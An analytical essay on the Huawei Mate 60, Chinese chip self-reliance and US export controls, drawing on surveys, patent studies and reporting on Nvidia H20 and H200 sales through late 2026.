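Huawei held its autumn product event on 25 September, the second anniversary of its executive Meng Wanzhou's return from detention in Canada. Yu Chengdong, who runs the consumer business, thanked "the whole nation" for its support while the audience chanted "far, far ahead", a phrase that had spread online with the phone. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Huawei Disappoints Viewers by not Discussing Mate 60 Phones at Product Launch* reports that he did not discuss the Mate 60 itself. Huawei could leave the political claims to others, such as the social media users in Global Times' *Huawei makes high-profile comeback with launch of all-scenario products* (2023) who called the company's return "a slap in the face" for Washington.

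### How well the chip supports the claims

The celebration mixed three claims: that the controls had failed, that the phone vindicated self-reliance, and that buying it was patriotic.

The controls did fail at one of their aims. The 2019 and 2020 rules were meant to keep Huawei and SMIC from making chips more advanced than 10 nanometres, and the October 2022 rules were meant to push Chinese factories back behind the 14-nanometre generation. SMIC advanced instead, though much of its progress came before October 2022. It was selling simpler 7-nanometre chips for mining cryptocurrency by July 2022 at the latest, and it had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020.

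American officials had also let much of the necessary machinery through. When they put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, they made refusal the default only for items "uniquely required" to make advanced chips. Few machines met that description, because most can also make older chips. CSIS cites a Reuters count of 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's suppliers in the six months to April 2021. The phone is therefore good evidence that Washington wrote those controls badly, but weaker evidence that tighter ones could not work.

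The main argument on the American side is about cost. SMIC could not buy EUV lithography machines, so it printed the finest patterns with older equipment in several passes, each of which adds expense and a chance of error. SMIC has not disclosed the yield of its N+2 process, meaning the share of chips on a wafer that work, but its predecessor's was reportedly around 50%. Global Voices' *In China, questions remain ahead of Huawei's launch of Mate 60 phone* (2023) infers that the chip cost many times more than those in rival phones. A 50% yield would only double the cost of each working chip compared with a perfect process, so the extra passes would have to account for the rest.

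Douglas Fuller of Copenhagen Business School made the same point about volume in VOA's *China's Propaganda Victory Over US Sanctions*, a fact-check by the US government's international broadcaster. He said that making a chip that works and making millions without bankrupting the company are "two very, very different things". Hudson Institute's *Mate 60 Pro Proves American Export Bans Are Working*, from a conservative Washington think tank, argues that raising China's costs is the purpose of the export controls. In April 2024 Huawei released another phone with an advanced Chinese processor, the Pura 70. Fortune (2024) noted that Chinese chipmakers had either solved the production problem or decided to bear its cost. A government that ranks security above price may accept that cost.

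The phone is weaker evidence of Chinese self-reliance than of the export controls' failure. TechInsights found memory and storage chips in it from the South Korean company SK Hynix, although pro-China accounts on X shared an identical message claiming that every component was Chinese. SK Hynix says it stopped dealing with Huawei after the American sanctions. Even an article in China Daily acknowledged that four American companies dominate the market for the radio parts a 5G phone needs.

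The factory was even more dependent on foreign technology. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment that a 7-nanometre plant requires, and that Huawei had probably designed the chip with pirated American software. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, citing Bloomberg, reports that a Shenzhen city fund helped Huawei acquire lithography machines from 2019 and that Huawei hired former ASML employees. The chip's design was a real Chinese achievement. CSIS rated it at least equal to the best Western phone chips of the 7-nanometre era, and it combined the processor and the 5G modem on one chip, which Apple did not expect to do for another three years. But HiSilicon had acquired that skill while it could still use TSMC's factories and American software, so advocates of integration could also cite the phone as evidence for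 their view.

Sales figures can't establish whether people bought the Mate 60 out of patriotism. Huawei's phone sales were already recovering before the release, growing 28% in the second quarter of 2023, according to TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 60 Pro*. The company raised its expected sales for 2023 from 30 million phones to about 40 million, and analysts with ties to its suppliers expected 60 million in 2024, a quarter of the 2019 total. The "sold out" notices are weak evidence of demand, because a small first batch would also have sold out. Global Voices reports that officials barred government employees from using iPhones about a week after the release, so some of the switching may have been compulsory. It also found no sign that Chinese consumers had lost their enthusiasm for Apple. By April 2024, Fortune was describing Huawei's rise and Apple's fall together.

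Calls to buy Huawei began before the October rules. In *The Huawei Case Sparks Anti-American, "Support Huawei" Sentiments on Weibo*, Koetse described hundreds of users making them when the US Justice Department charged the company in early 2019.

### What researchers have measured

A study of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site popular with educated young people, comes closest to a coded count of posts about Huawei. *The Comments of Chinese Zhihu Netizens on the U.S. Sanctions Against Huawei* covers replies to a question of 15 May 2020, the day Washington announced that year's first round of chip restrictions. The page drew more than 25 million views. The researchers took the 327 answers with at least ten likes and coded their themes:

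- 62% expressed strong feeling against American hegemony.
- 56% wanted China to sanction American companies in return.
- 53% said the real purpose was to slow China's high-tech industry.
- 52% treated Huawei as a pioneer and symbol of Chinese industry.

The wording of the October 2022 rule later supported much of what the 53% believed. But the sample leans towards agreement, because choosing answers by likes favours popular opinions and 56 of the 327 writers said they had a stake in Huawei. Most of the anger was also about retaliation, and someone who wants to punish Boeing may not want to pay more for a worse Chinese chip.

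Official language changed even earlier. *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025) analysed roughly half a million science and technology articles from more than 650 Chinese newspapers between 2005 and 2021. Many of these newspapers belong to particular government bodies, so the articles show how ideas spread through the state. *Why China is going it alone on technology*, a post by one of the co-authors in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, explains that terms such as "information security" became much more common in late 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Use of terms such as "chokepoint" and "self-reliance" jumped in 2018, when Washington cut off ZTE.

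Tan and colleagues suggest how this strengthened one side of the debate. Chinese government agencies had different priorities and disagreed about the risks of depending on foreign technology. An unexpected shock made one risk obvious to all of them, and leaders could use it to bring the agencies into line. On this account, advocates of integration inside the state didn't need to be persuaded one by one. A co-author warns that the evidence is a correlation, though the team also examined the most obvious rival explanation, Xi's rise to power, and found it unconvincing. The articles they studied stop in 2021, so they cannot show whether the October 2022 export controls caused another jump.

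The strongest evidence on public opinion comes from experiments. In *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, Steinberg and Tan (2022) ran three surveys of about 3,000 Chinese internet users each. They asked whether China should raise or lower its trade barriers, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher numbers meant freer trade. Before answering, a randomly chosen group read that the United States had raised its own barriers.

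| Survey | Wanted higher barriers, no reminder | Wanted higher barriers, after reminder | Fall in average support for trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 13% | 26% | about 0.7 points |
| July–August 2019 | 53% | 68% | 0.7 points |
| April–May 2021 | 52% | 70% | 0.9 points |

The reminder had a similar effect each time, under both Trump and Biden. In parallel experiments about technology in the first two surveys, a reminder of American restrictions also made people much less willing to cooperate with foreign firms.

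The change between surveys was much larger than the effect of the reminder. In April 2019, 13% of those who read no reminder wanted higher barriers. By that summer, after Washington had sharply raised tariffs and put Huawei on the Entity List, 53% did. The surveys did not question the same people twice, but Steinberg and Tan found that differences in age, income and similar traits could not explain the shift. The share was about the same in spring 2021, after Washington had also cut off Huawei's chips and listed SMIC. A question about tariffs may not capture some feelings about chips, and the pandemic began between the last two surveys. Still, the pattern fits the newspaper study, in which the early shocks accounted for most of the change.

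American restrictions also seem to have made Chinese people less favorable to trade with other countries. Only about 9% of the reminder's effect in the 2021 survey came through hostility to trade with the United States, and the rest came through a cooler attitude to trade in general. The true share may be higher, because respondents who already had little enthusiasm for American trade could not lower their scores much further. Steinberg and Tan put it below 40% even after a generous allowance for the order of their questions. Chinese officials, by contrast, told companies to phase out only American chips after the ZTE ban.

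Two other studies point in the same direction. Sha's *The Political Economy of Trade Deliberalization* argues that the trade war fuelled anti-Americanism, using survey panels up to 2018 to compare places with more and less exposure to American trade. Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025), in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, found that internet users became more willing to give their data to private companies after being reminded of American sanctions on Chinese technology firms or of the AI race between the two countries. The researchers think nationalism was the likely reason, especially among men and graduates. This willingness is closer to what techno-nationalists ask for than an angry post is, because it involves giving something up for Chinese industry.

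### Critics, censors and paid enthusiasm

After the Mate 60's release, Chinese social media showed more approval of the phone than people felt, though how much more is unknown. Huawei advertised heavily on the platforms. According to Global Voices, users alleged that platforms hid negative comments, and the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu suspended one user for a month after he said the phone overheated. Censors also removed a security company's report that police software could extract data from more than 300 apps on the phone. VOA found identical, synchronised posts about the phone on X and took them as signs of a Chinese government campaign. VOA is a US government broadcaster and has that government's interests to consider, but anyone can check whether the posts match. China blocks X, so those posts were aimed at foreigners and are weak evidence of opinion in China.

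Propaganda can also change what people are willing to say. In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, Fisman, Li and Miao (2025) showed Chinese respondents short videos about a proposed public security law and then let them send feedback to the government. Nationalist videos in favour of the law cut the share who sent critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, or 42%, while critical videos raised it by 6.6 points. If nationalist videos about a phone work in the same way, some people who disliked the celebration would have kept quiet even without censorship.

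Propaganda does not explain the survey results so easily. In two of Steinberg and Tan's three surveys, the people who followed the news most closely were the most favourable to open trade. The party newspaper People's Daily supported free trade throughout, even in the summer of 2019, when it also backed retaliation. Advocates of integration could therefore quote official statements, and their arguments still had some influence on the public. When Steinberg and Tan told respondents that retaliatory tariffs would break World Trade Organization rules, support for trade rose by 0.4 points.

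Criticizing waste was safer than praising foreign suppliers. The Tsinghua professor Wei Shaojun warned about overheated enthusiasm in 2020, and two years later he was still speaking publicly as a leading figure in the industry. Like the state planning agency, he wanted the money spent better and did not question the aim.

Hu Qili's older argument that China could not build a chip industry behind closed doors is harder to make when the foreign supplier has cut off sales. A scholar who no longer makes it may have changed his mind, decided not to publish, or had an article removed, and readers cannot tell which. The clearest change in opinion in the evidence is among internet users. The share who wanted freer trade fell from 74% in April 2019 to 26% that summer, without a reminder in either case. Opinion surveys cannot show whether scholars' views changed too.

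### Later phones and DeepSeek

Huawei's later phones seem to have drawn a more ordinary response, though the evidence is thin. The Pura 70 had a stronger claim to being Chinese than the Mate 60, with 33 components from China and only five from elsewhere, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. But its launch did not embarrass a visiting American commerce secretary, as the Mate 60's had, and Huawei had already surprised the world once. When the company launched the Pura X in 2025, a hashtag pairing Huawei with its new celebrity ambassador, the actress Liu Yifei, reached 24.71 million views and the top of Weibo's search list, according to the marketing site Dao Insights.

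In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a language model that CSIS describes as roughly matching those of the leading American companies, though it was built with fewer resources. R1 was a better argument than the Mate 60 that the controls had failed, but a weaker one for self-reliance, because DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips. People who wanted China to keep buying from Nvidia could have welcomed R1 as warmly as people who wanted to replace Nvidia.

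Pride in Huawei has not protected the company from ridicule. According to China Heritage, Chinese internet users mocked Yu Chengdong in 2026 by comparing the "wa-wa" noise a traditional bamboo toy makes when spun to the sound of the audience at one of his car launches in 2023. Others posted edited videos and AI-generated images of Yu. Huawei considered some of this material defamatory and filed complaints.

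## What Chinese chip buyers and chip makers did

Companies' purchases are better evidence than social media posts of whether American pressure won people over to self-reliance, because a company that buys a slower chip or a less reliable machine has to work with it, while praising a Huawei phone online requires no sacrifice. Companies' preference for foreign chips had also long been one of the main obstacles to the self-reliance policy, so their choices mattered politically.

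In his 2021 survey for American Affairs, Triolo wrote that Chinese companies in competitive global markets, left to themselves, "prefer to use the best available technologies". At the time, Chinese suppliers could meet only about 10% of the country's demand for chips. In 2019 Naura had 1% of the market for etching machines, which carve circuits into silicon, and AMEC had less. A phone maker that chose worse Chinese parts would have lost customers to competitors that used better ones.

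### How a ban could change a buyer's mind

A cut-off helps Chinese suppliers, because customers who can't buy abroad have to buy at home. *Why China Succeeds* (2026) argues that American sanctions since 2018 may have sped up self-sufficiency by keeping foreign competitors out of the Chinese market and giving Chinese substitutes room to mature. The main example is Huawei, which lost access to Oracle's business-management software and had its own replacement by 2022, with support from many Chinese manufacturers. Captive customers are especially useful to makers of chipmaking machines, because many faults in these machines show up only in a working factory.

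A ban on one company also changes the calculation for others. Suppose that a Chinese product costs a company *c* more each year than the foreign one, counting its poorer performance, and that losing the foreign supply would cost *L*. If the company puts the chance of a ban in any year at *p*, buying Chinese makes sense once

*p* × *L* > *c*.

As a hypothetical example, if the Chinese product costs an extra 10 million yuan a year and a cut-off would cost 200 million, the company should switch once it thinks the chance of a ban is above 5%. The ZTE ban probably raised that estimate for every large Chinese technology company, including those the US government had never mentioned. Each new customer helps the Chinese supplier improve, which lowers the extra cost of using its product, so a company that has switched may stay even after it thinks a ban has become less likely.

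Once a company has paid to replace its foreign machines with Chinese ones, it doesn't want rivals to go back to better foreign machines. It therefore has a reason to join Chinese suppliers in asking the state for subsidies, procurement rules and limits on imports. Officials who favour self-reliance would gain allies among the companies that used to resist them.

The memory maker YMTC is the clearest case of a company protecting itself against export controls. According to Allen's paper on chipmaking machines for CSIS, which cites Nikkei Asia, YMTC began a campaign in 2019 to remove American products from its supply chain. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign full time, and the company formed several new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, so it was acting only on the fear of a future ban.

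### The domestic share of tools and chips

Most of the industry moved later than YMTC. The table combines Triolo's figure for early 2021, Allen's estimates for 2023, and estimates from Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell's CSIS paper on localisation. The forecast for AI chips comes from the research firm TrendForce.

| What Chinese customers bought | Date | Share from Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
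| Chipmaking tools | before the 2022 controls | 10–15% |
| Chipmaking tools | 2023 | 9.6% or 15%, depending on the estimate |
| Chipmaking tools | 2024 | 25% |
| Chipmaking tools | 2025 | 35% |
| All chips | early 2021 | about 10% |
| All chips | 2025 | about 30% |
| AI chips | 2026 (forecast) | 50% |

Chinese suppliers' share of the home market for chipmaking tools passed the 30% target in Made in China 2025, but their share for all chips fell far short of the official 70% target. In etching and thin-film deposition, Chinese toolmakers now supply 40% of the home market. Naura reportedly provides 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines.

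Oddly, though, the Chinese share of the tool market was no higher in 2023, the first full year of the October rules, than before them. Stockpiling can explain this. The rush to buy foreign machines before the next ban pushed the Chinese share down, and when the rush ended the share would have risen again even if Chinese toolmakers had sold nothing extra. But the end of stockpiling can't account for the whole jump. If Chinese sales had stayed flat, foreign sales would have had to fall by about two thirds for the Chinese share to rise from 15% to 35%. Shivakumar and his colleagues quote an earlier CSIS study that found many American toolmakers were still increasing their sales to China. Chinese toolmakers must therefore have sold a good deal more.

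They probably sold most of it to factories making older kinds of chip. The October rules still allowed the sale of machines for those factories, so Washington had not forced these customers to buy Chinese ones. Shivakumar and his colleagues give three reasons why buyers of older chips made a similar switch: they wanted to hedge against new controls, the government was pushing them, and the Chinese products had become more competitive. Market shares don't show how much each reason mattered.

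Government pressure was clearly decisive for some buyers. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecommunications operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, and by late 2024 the state-owned operator China Mobile had reached over 95% localisation in its new data centres, according to the AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *How Chinese Chipmakers Could React to Tighter U.S. Export Controls* (2025). Two of these centres, in Hohhot and Harbin, rely almost entirely on Chinese GPUs. Because China Mobile is a state company following an order, its purchases are little evidence of what it would have preferred.

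Private companies had more choice, and several hedged. According to the same digest, the search company Baidu and the delivery company Meituan were exploring ways to combine Huawei's Ascend AI chips with other processors. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 units of its own AI chip, the Zhenwu 810E, which it claims is comparable to Nvidia's H20. Shivakumar and his colleagues count at least nine Chinese AI chipmakers with more than 10,000 units shipped or on order, including Huawei, Baidu and Cambricon. Alibaba and Baidu now both buy and sell chips, so limits on Nvidia would help their chip businesses but hurt the parts of each company that need Nvidia's chips. Both were already designing AI chips by early 2021, so the October rules did not prompt them to begin.

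Counting these chips as Chinese also overstates how self-reliant the buyers are. According to congressional testimony relayed by the national security news site The Cipher Brief, Huawei used shell companies to trick TSMC into making about two million chiplets (small pieces of silicon that are combined into a processor) for its Ascend 910, so a customer who switched from Nvidia to Huawei may still have been buying silicon from the same Taiwanese factories.

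### What happened to companies on American lists

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used customer and supplier data up to the third quarter of 2023 to track 92 Chinese companies on the Entity List and two similar American lists. These companies lost more American suppliers and added more Chinese ones than similar Chinese companies that were not listed. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, so the new suppliers roughly replaced the old ones.

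Some of the replacements for American suppliers were foreign. Non-American companies that already supplied the targets saw their revenue rise after the listings, most clearly in countries allied with the United States. Allen's industry sources say Chinese factories require foreign toolmakers to remove American citizens from their supply chains and to ship from outside the United States. These customers were avoiding American suppliers, but many were content to buy Dutch or Japanese machines, whereas techno-nationalists want Chinese ones.

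The study also shows why Chinese companies that were not on the lists might fear losing American suppliers. After one of their Chinese customers became a target, American suppliers ended 50–75% more relationships with untargeted Chinese customers and formed 60–68% fewer new relationships in China. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers had become aware of the risk of further controls, or feared that other customers would pass their goods on to the targets. A Chinese company could therefore lose an American supplier without doing anything to attract Washington's attention, which is a good reason to find a Chinese one. The results are preliminary, and the counts treat a supplier of packaging and a supplier of lithography machines alike. The New York Fed reissued the paper as *Securing Technological Leadership?* in February 2025.

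New suppliers did not replace everything the targeted companies had lost. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, identified 182 companies on the Entity List among about 28,000 Chinese companies that filed patents regularly between 2006 and 2021. It compared them with unlisted companies in the same sector that had similar patent records. Listing cut a company's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality, measured by how often later patents cited them.

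The decline came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. The others filed more patents after they were listed, including more in high technology, perhaps because some that had rarely filed began filing more often. The most inventive companies in each industry also had smaller declines than others. Listed companies worked less with American and European inventors and more with those in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and other advanced Asian economies.

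The controls affected companies that Washington had not listed, which matters for whether buyers and suppliers would form a coalition. Cao and colleagues used patent citations to map which fields of technology draw on which others. Chinese companies in upstream fields, which supply ideas to the restricted ones, filed slightly more patents, while companies in downstream fields, which use the restricted fields' inventions, filed fewer. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) found the same pattern in data on publicly traded companies from 2000 to 2021. Sanctioned companies and their downstream partners earned lower profits and innovated less, while upstream companies became more productive and did more original research.

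Upstream companies gained, as the captive-market argument predicts, but their customers lost out. A buyer whose profits fall because its suppliers have got worse has more reason to complain about self-reliance than to lobby for it, unless it has concluded that it has permanently lost its foreign supply. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that in sectors where Chinese and American inventors drew less on each other's work, Chinese companies filed more patents but had lower profits, productivity and market value. The researchers describe this as "reinventing the wheel".

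American companies meanwhile retreated from the Chinese market. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared patent filings in technologies that Washington had and had not restricted. American applications in China fell by 12–40% in the restricted fields, while applications by Chinese companies at home did not fall significantly. Chinese suppliers therefore faced less foreign competition in their own market, but they also had fewer American patent filings to learn from.

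These studies mostly measure the effects of the Entity List from 2018 to 2021, because the patent data in both Cao and Han end before the October 2022 rules. They can show what happens to a company that Washington singles out. The effects of a rule covering a whole country are harder to measure because it leaves no unaffected Chinese companies for comparison.

### Patents that draw on Chinese science

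A broader measure of self-reliance covers years after 2022. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) traces where the science behind 6.7 million invention patents produced in China came from. Citations in Chinese patents are unreliable for this because they lean towards Chinese-language papers, so Chen and Esposito searched each patent's title and abstract for scientific phrases, such as "layered oxide structure", and found earlier papers that used the same phrases. They divided the credit for each phrase equally among those papers and assigned it to the countries that had produced them.

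Chinese papers made up 1% of the science behind Chinese patents in 2000 and 26% in 2025. The American share fell from 32% to 17%, and China overtook the United States in 2021. Semiconductors and AI are among the fields in which China now leads. But more of the ideas came from American researchers, who introduced 41% of the phrases more than ten years old, compared with 3% for Chinese researchers. These older phrases make up the great majority. Among newer phrases, the Chinese share rose from 7% to 46% and passed the American share in 2017.

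Both crossings came before October 2022, and the one in 2017 came before the ZTE ban. Chen and Esposito report no test for a break in 2022, and their start and end figures can't show whether the rise sped up after that year. Their data would be poorly suited to detecting a change anyway. The database of papers dates from January 2024, so it covers little more than a year of research published after the October rules, and scientific phrases take decades to spread widely through patents.

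Another problem with the method is that it splits each phrase equally among all the earlier papers that used it, so a country's share rises when it publishes more, even if inventors go on reading the same papers as before. China began publishing more papers than America after 2018, which partly explains the crossing three years later. The rise is real in the sense that Chinese inventors now have far more relevant science at home, but it reflects decades of spending on universities and laboratories, not a decision by companies to give up foreign suppliers. By Han and colleagues' measure, China's dependence on American technology peaked around 2009 and has declined since, which fits this longer history.

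### How Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia

Chinese AI developers went to considerable trouble to keep using American chips. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, describe several ways of doing so:

- Stockpiling. Companies bought heavily whenever they expected new restrictions, and the practice continued with each later round.
- Permitted chips. They used weaker models that Washington still allowed, such as the H20.
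- Resellers and subsidiaries. They bought restricted chips on the black market, or through affiliates that Washington had not put on its lists.
- Rented computing. Two companies on the Entity List, iFlytek and SenseTime, used restricted A100s through a cloud company, according to the Financial Times.

Tencent, which makes games and runs the messaging app WeChat, is the best-documented case. Its chairman, Pony Ma, had said in May 2018 that the ZTE ban showed China's advanced mobile payments were worth little without its own chips and operating systems. In November 2024 Tencent released a large language model, Hunyuan-Large, and said it had trained the model on H20s. The H20 has about three quarters of the banned H100's performance but more memory, 96 gigabytes against 80 in the usual H100.

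Tencent's engineers compensated for the slower chip with software. They built the model as a "mixture of experts", in which only some parts work on each piece of text, and stored numbers in a shorter format to save memory. They also spread the model across many GPUs with a system that limits the delay from moving data between them. The code depends on a communications library that runs only on Nvidia's GPUs. Six years after Ma's remark, Tencent was working to get more out of Nvidia's chips, which made it harder to switch to other chips.

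Gupta and colleagues also found that Tencent had named banned chips in its own publications. Its May 2024 image generator ran on A100s, which a company could have bought legally before October 2022. A research team that had announced a video-game model as Tencent's work later reported experiments with eight H100s. Those are harder to explain by early purchases, but the team could have rented them, so neither case proves smuggling.

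Some Chinese buyers have bought banned Nvidia chips from smugglers. The Cipher Brief describes a ring trading in 2024 as "Luxuriate Your Life" that reportedly bought $390 million worth of Dell and Supermicro servers containing the chips. The ring shipped the servers to Malaysia for delivery to customers in China. Vendors in Shenzhen's electronics markets have also sold hundreds of restricted chips. Nobody knows the total, and these cases don't show how many buyers settled for Huawei's chips instead. But a customer who pays a smuggler for an Nvidia server, with no warranty and some legal risk, evidently doesn't see a Chinese one as an equal substitute.

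American analysts disagree about whether the controls worked. Gupta and colleagues call controls on hardware futile. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that they still impose a large extra cost on Chinese AI, even with the present level of smuggling. Either way, Chinese developers wanted the chips enough to pay extra to get around the controls.

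### Whether the companies changed their minds

Toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC did not need persuading, since they had always stood to gain from self-reliance and the controls brought them customers. Huawei has become the most prominent corporate advocate of self-reliance since Washington cut it off. In February 2025 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that his worries about China's production of advanced chips had eased. He also said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, called that date "not credible" for the most advanced chips. Ren's remarks were well-placed lobbying, but Huawei had no foreign suppliers left to protect, so its support for self-reliance shows little about companies that still had them.

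Chip factories mostly tried to protect themselves against being cut off from supplies. YMTC removed American products before it had to. Many others bought Chinese machines for their older production lines, but also stockpiled foreign machines and demanded that foreign suppliers keep Americans out of the supply chain. They had come to see American supply as unreliable, which is a lasting change, but few seem to have decided that Chinese machines were worth buying for their own sake.

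AI developers had limited choices. Tencent bought the best chip Nvidia was allowed to sell in China, and Baidu and Meituan explored using Ascend chips alongside others. Developers' purchases since late 2025 don't reliably show what they want, because Beijing has been discouraging them from buying Nvidia chips.

A company could stop opposing techno-nationalist policy without becoming techno-nationalist itself. In the formula above, state support for Huawei lowers *c*, the cost of a Chinese substitute, which makes the insurance cheaper for every company that needs it. Tencent could keep training its models on Nvidia's chips and still welcome a subsidy for Huawei's, as long as nobody forced it to switch.

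## What Beijing did when Washington loosened the controls

In 2025, just after Washington relaxed its limits on the H20, Beijing began to make companies choose between Nvidia's chips and Chinese ones. If American pressure alone had kept advocates of self-reliance influential, their influence should have weakened when the pressure eased, and officials should have let companies buy the chips they wanted.

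The test is imperfect because the limits on chipmaking machines stayed in place, and not every Chinese specialist saw any easing. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Chinese news site Guancha.cn that Trump's repeal of some of Biden's AI orders "in no sense represents a relaxation" of the competition (*The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, 2026).

### The H20: barred, released, then refused

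In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which stopped the trade. In mid-July it reversed the decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained on CNBC that Washington was not selling China its best chips but wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. His remark gave Chinese advocates of self-reliance a strong argument, because an American cabinet member had described the sales as a way to keep China dependent.

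The Financial Times reported in August, citing unnamed sources, that some senior Chinese leaders had found the remark insulting. The industry ministry, the state planning agency (NDRC) and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, then moved to discourage purchases of the H20. But the remark cannot have started the policy, because Bloomberg had reported in September 2024, ten months before Lutnick spoke, that regulators were advising companies to avoid the H20. The remark more probably helped officials who already wanted to keep the chip out, and made it awkward to argue for buying it.

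Beijing then went further. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. In August officials urged companies not to use the chip, especially for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the Cyberspace Administration told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China.

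Reuters reported in November that data centres with any state funding could use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips already installed, or cancel orders for them. Regulators would decide case by case on projects nearer completion. Removing working chips is expensive, so this directive is better evidence of Beijing's conviction than the earlier advice. The report appeared less than a week after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce, although the directive may have been issued before the truce.

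### The H200: a better chip on awkward terms

In December 2025 Trump offered China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 and can train modern AI models. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials had come to think that selling it could slow China's push for chip independence, a more carefully worded version of Lutnick's reasoning.

The chips had to travel from TSMC's factories to the United States for inspection before going on to China, which let Washington collect its 25%. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that an independent tester in the United States had to check the chips' performance and security, and that shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use.

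Beijing's response was mixed. The NDRC and the industry ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and what for, and considered limiting imports to companies that also bought Chinese chips. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, citing Reuters, says China agreed in January to import several hundred thousand. By May, Washington had cleared ten companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had delivered none. The companies had held back after guidance from the Chinese government. Reuters' sources attributed that guidance to unspecified changes on the American side.

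Washington licensed more buyers over the summer, but deliveries were still negligible in mid-July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

By then officials had begun to relent. According to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026), they told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s. Each company had to apply, giving a quantity and a reason, and the total might stay below 200,000. Officials were responding to strong demand for computing power. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Later that month, market sources cited in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) said Beijing was directly pressing the same kind of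 company to use more domestic chips.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). According to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them.

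By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report. Even if all ten companies cleared in May had received 10,000 each, six times as many chips would have been waiting as had been delivered.

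The delay cost the companies money. Sen reports in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* that by late October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly triple the price a year earlier, when Washington still banned exports of the chip outright. Growing demand for AI accounts for some of the rise, but Beijing chose not to lower the price by releasing the chips in Hong Kong.

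### The position at the end of 2026

Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips, after selling $2.4 billion worth to China in the previous quarter. China had already been refusing most deliveries, Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise said, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reports that three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not expect the policy allowing H200 sales to change. The H200 was therefore still legal to sell, but Nvidia had stopped shipping it and the Chinese government was holding most of the stock outside the mainland.

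Washington was by then tightening other rules. The November curb on renting advanced chips abroad hit Chinese developers who had used data centres in Southeast Asia to get around the export controls. In early December congressional leaders agreed to put three more bills into the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes them:

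- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips of the Blackwell class, a generation above the H200, for at least 18 months.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools, and make foreign toolmakers such as ASML get American permission to service restricted machines already in China.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips after export.

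### Backdoors and remote shut-off

Beijing accused Nvidia over backdoors and kill switches, drawing much of its case from American politicians. A backdoor is a hidden way for someone other than a device's owner to read its data or control it. A kill switch lets an outsider shut the device down remotely.

In spring 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who had once designed chips, was planning a bill to track whether chips were where their export licences allowed and to prevent them from starting up without a proper licence. Foster said that Nvidia had already built much of the tracking technology into its chips, and independent experts agreed. The Chip Security Act, which eight House members introduced on 15 May, included the tracking but not the licence check at startup (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025).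 In July the White House's AI Action Plan endorsed the idea of tracking chips.

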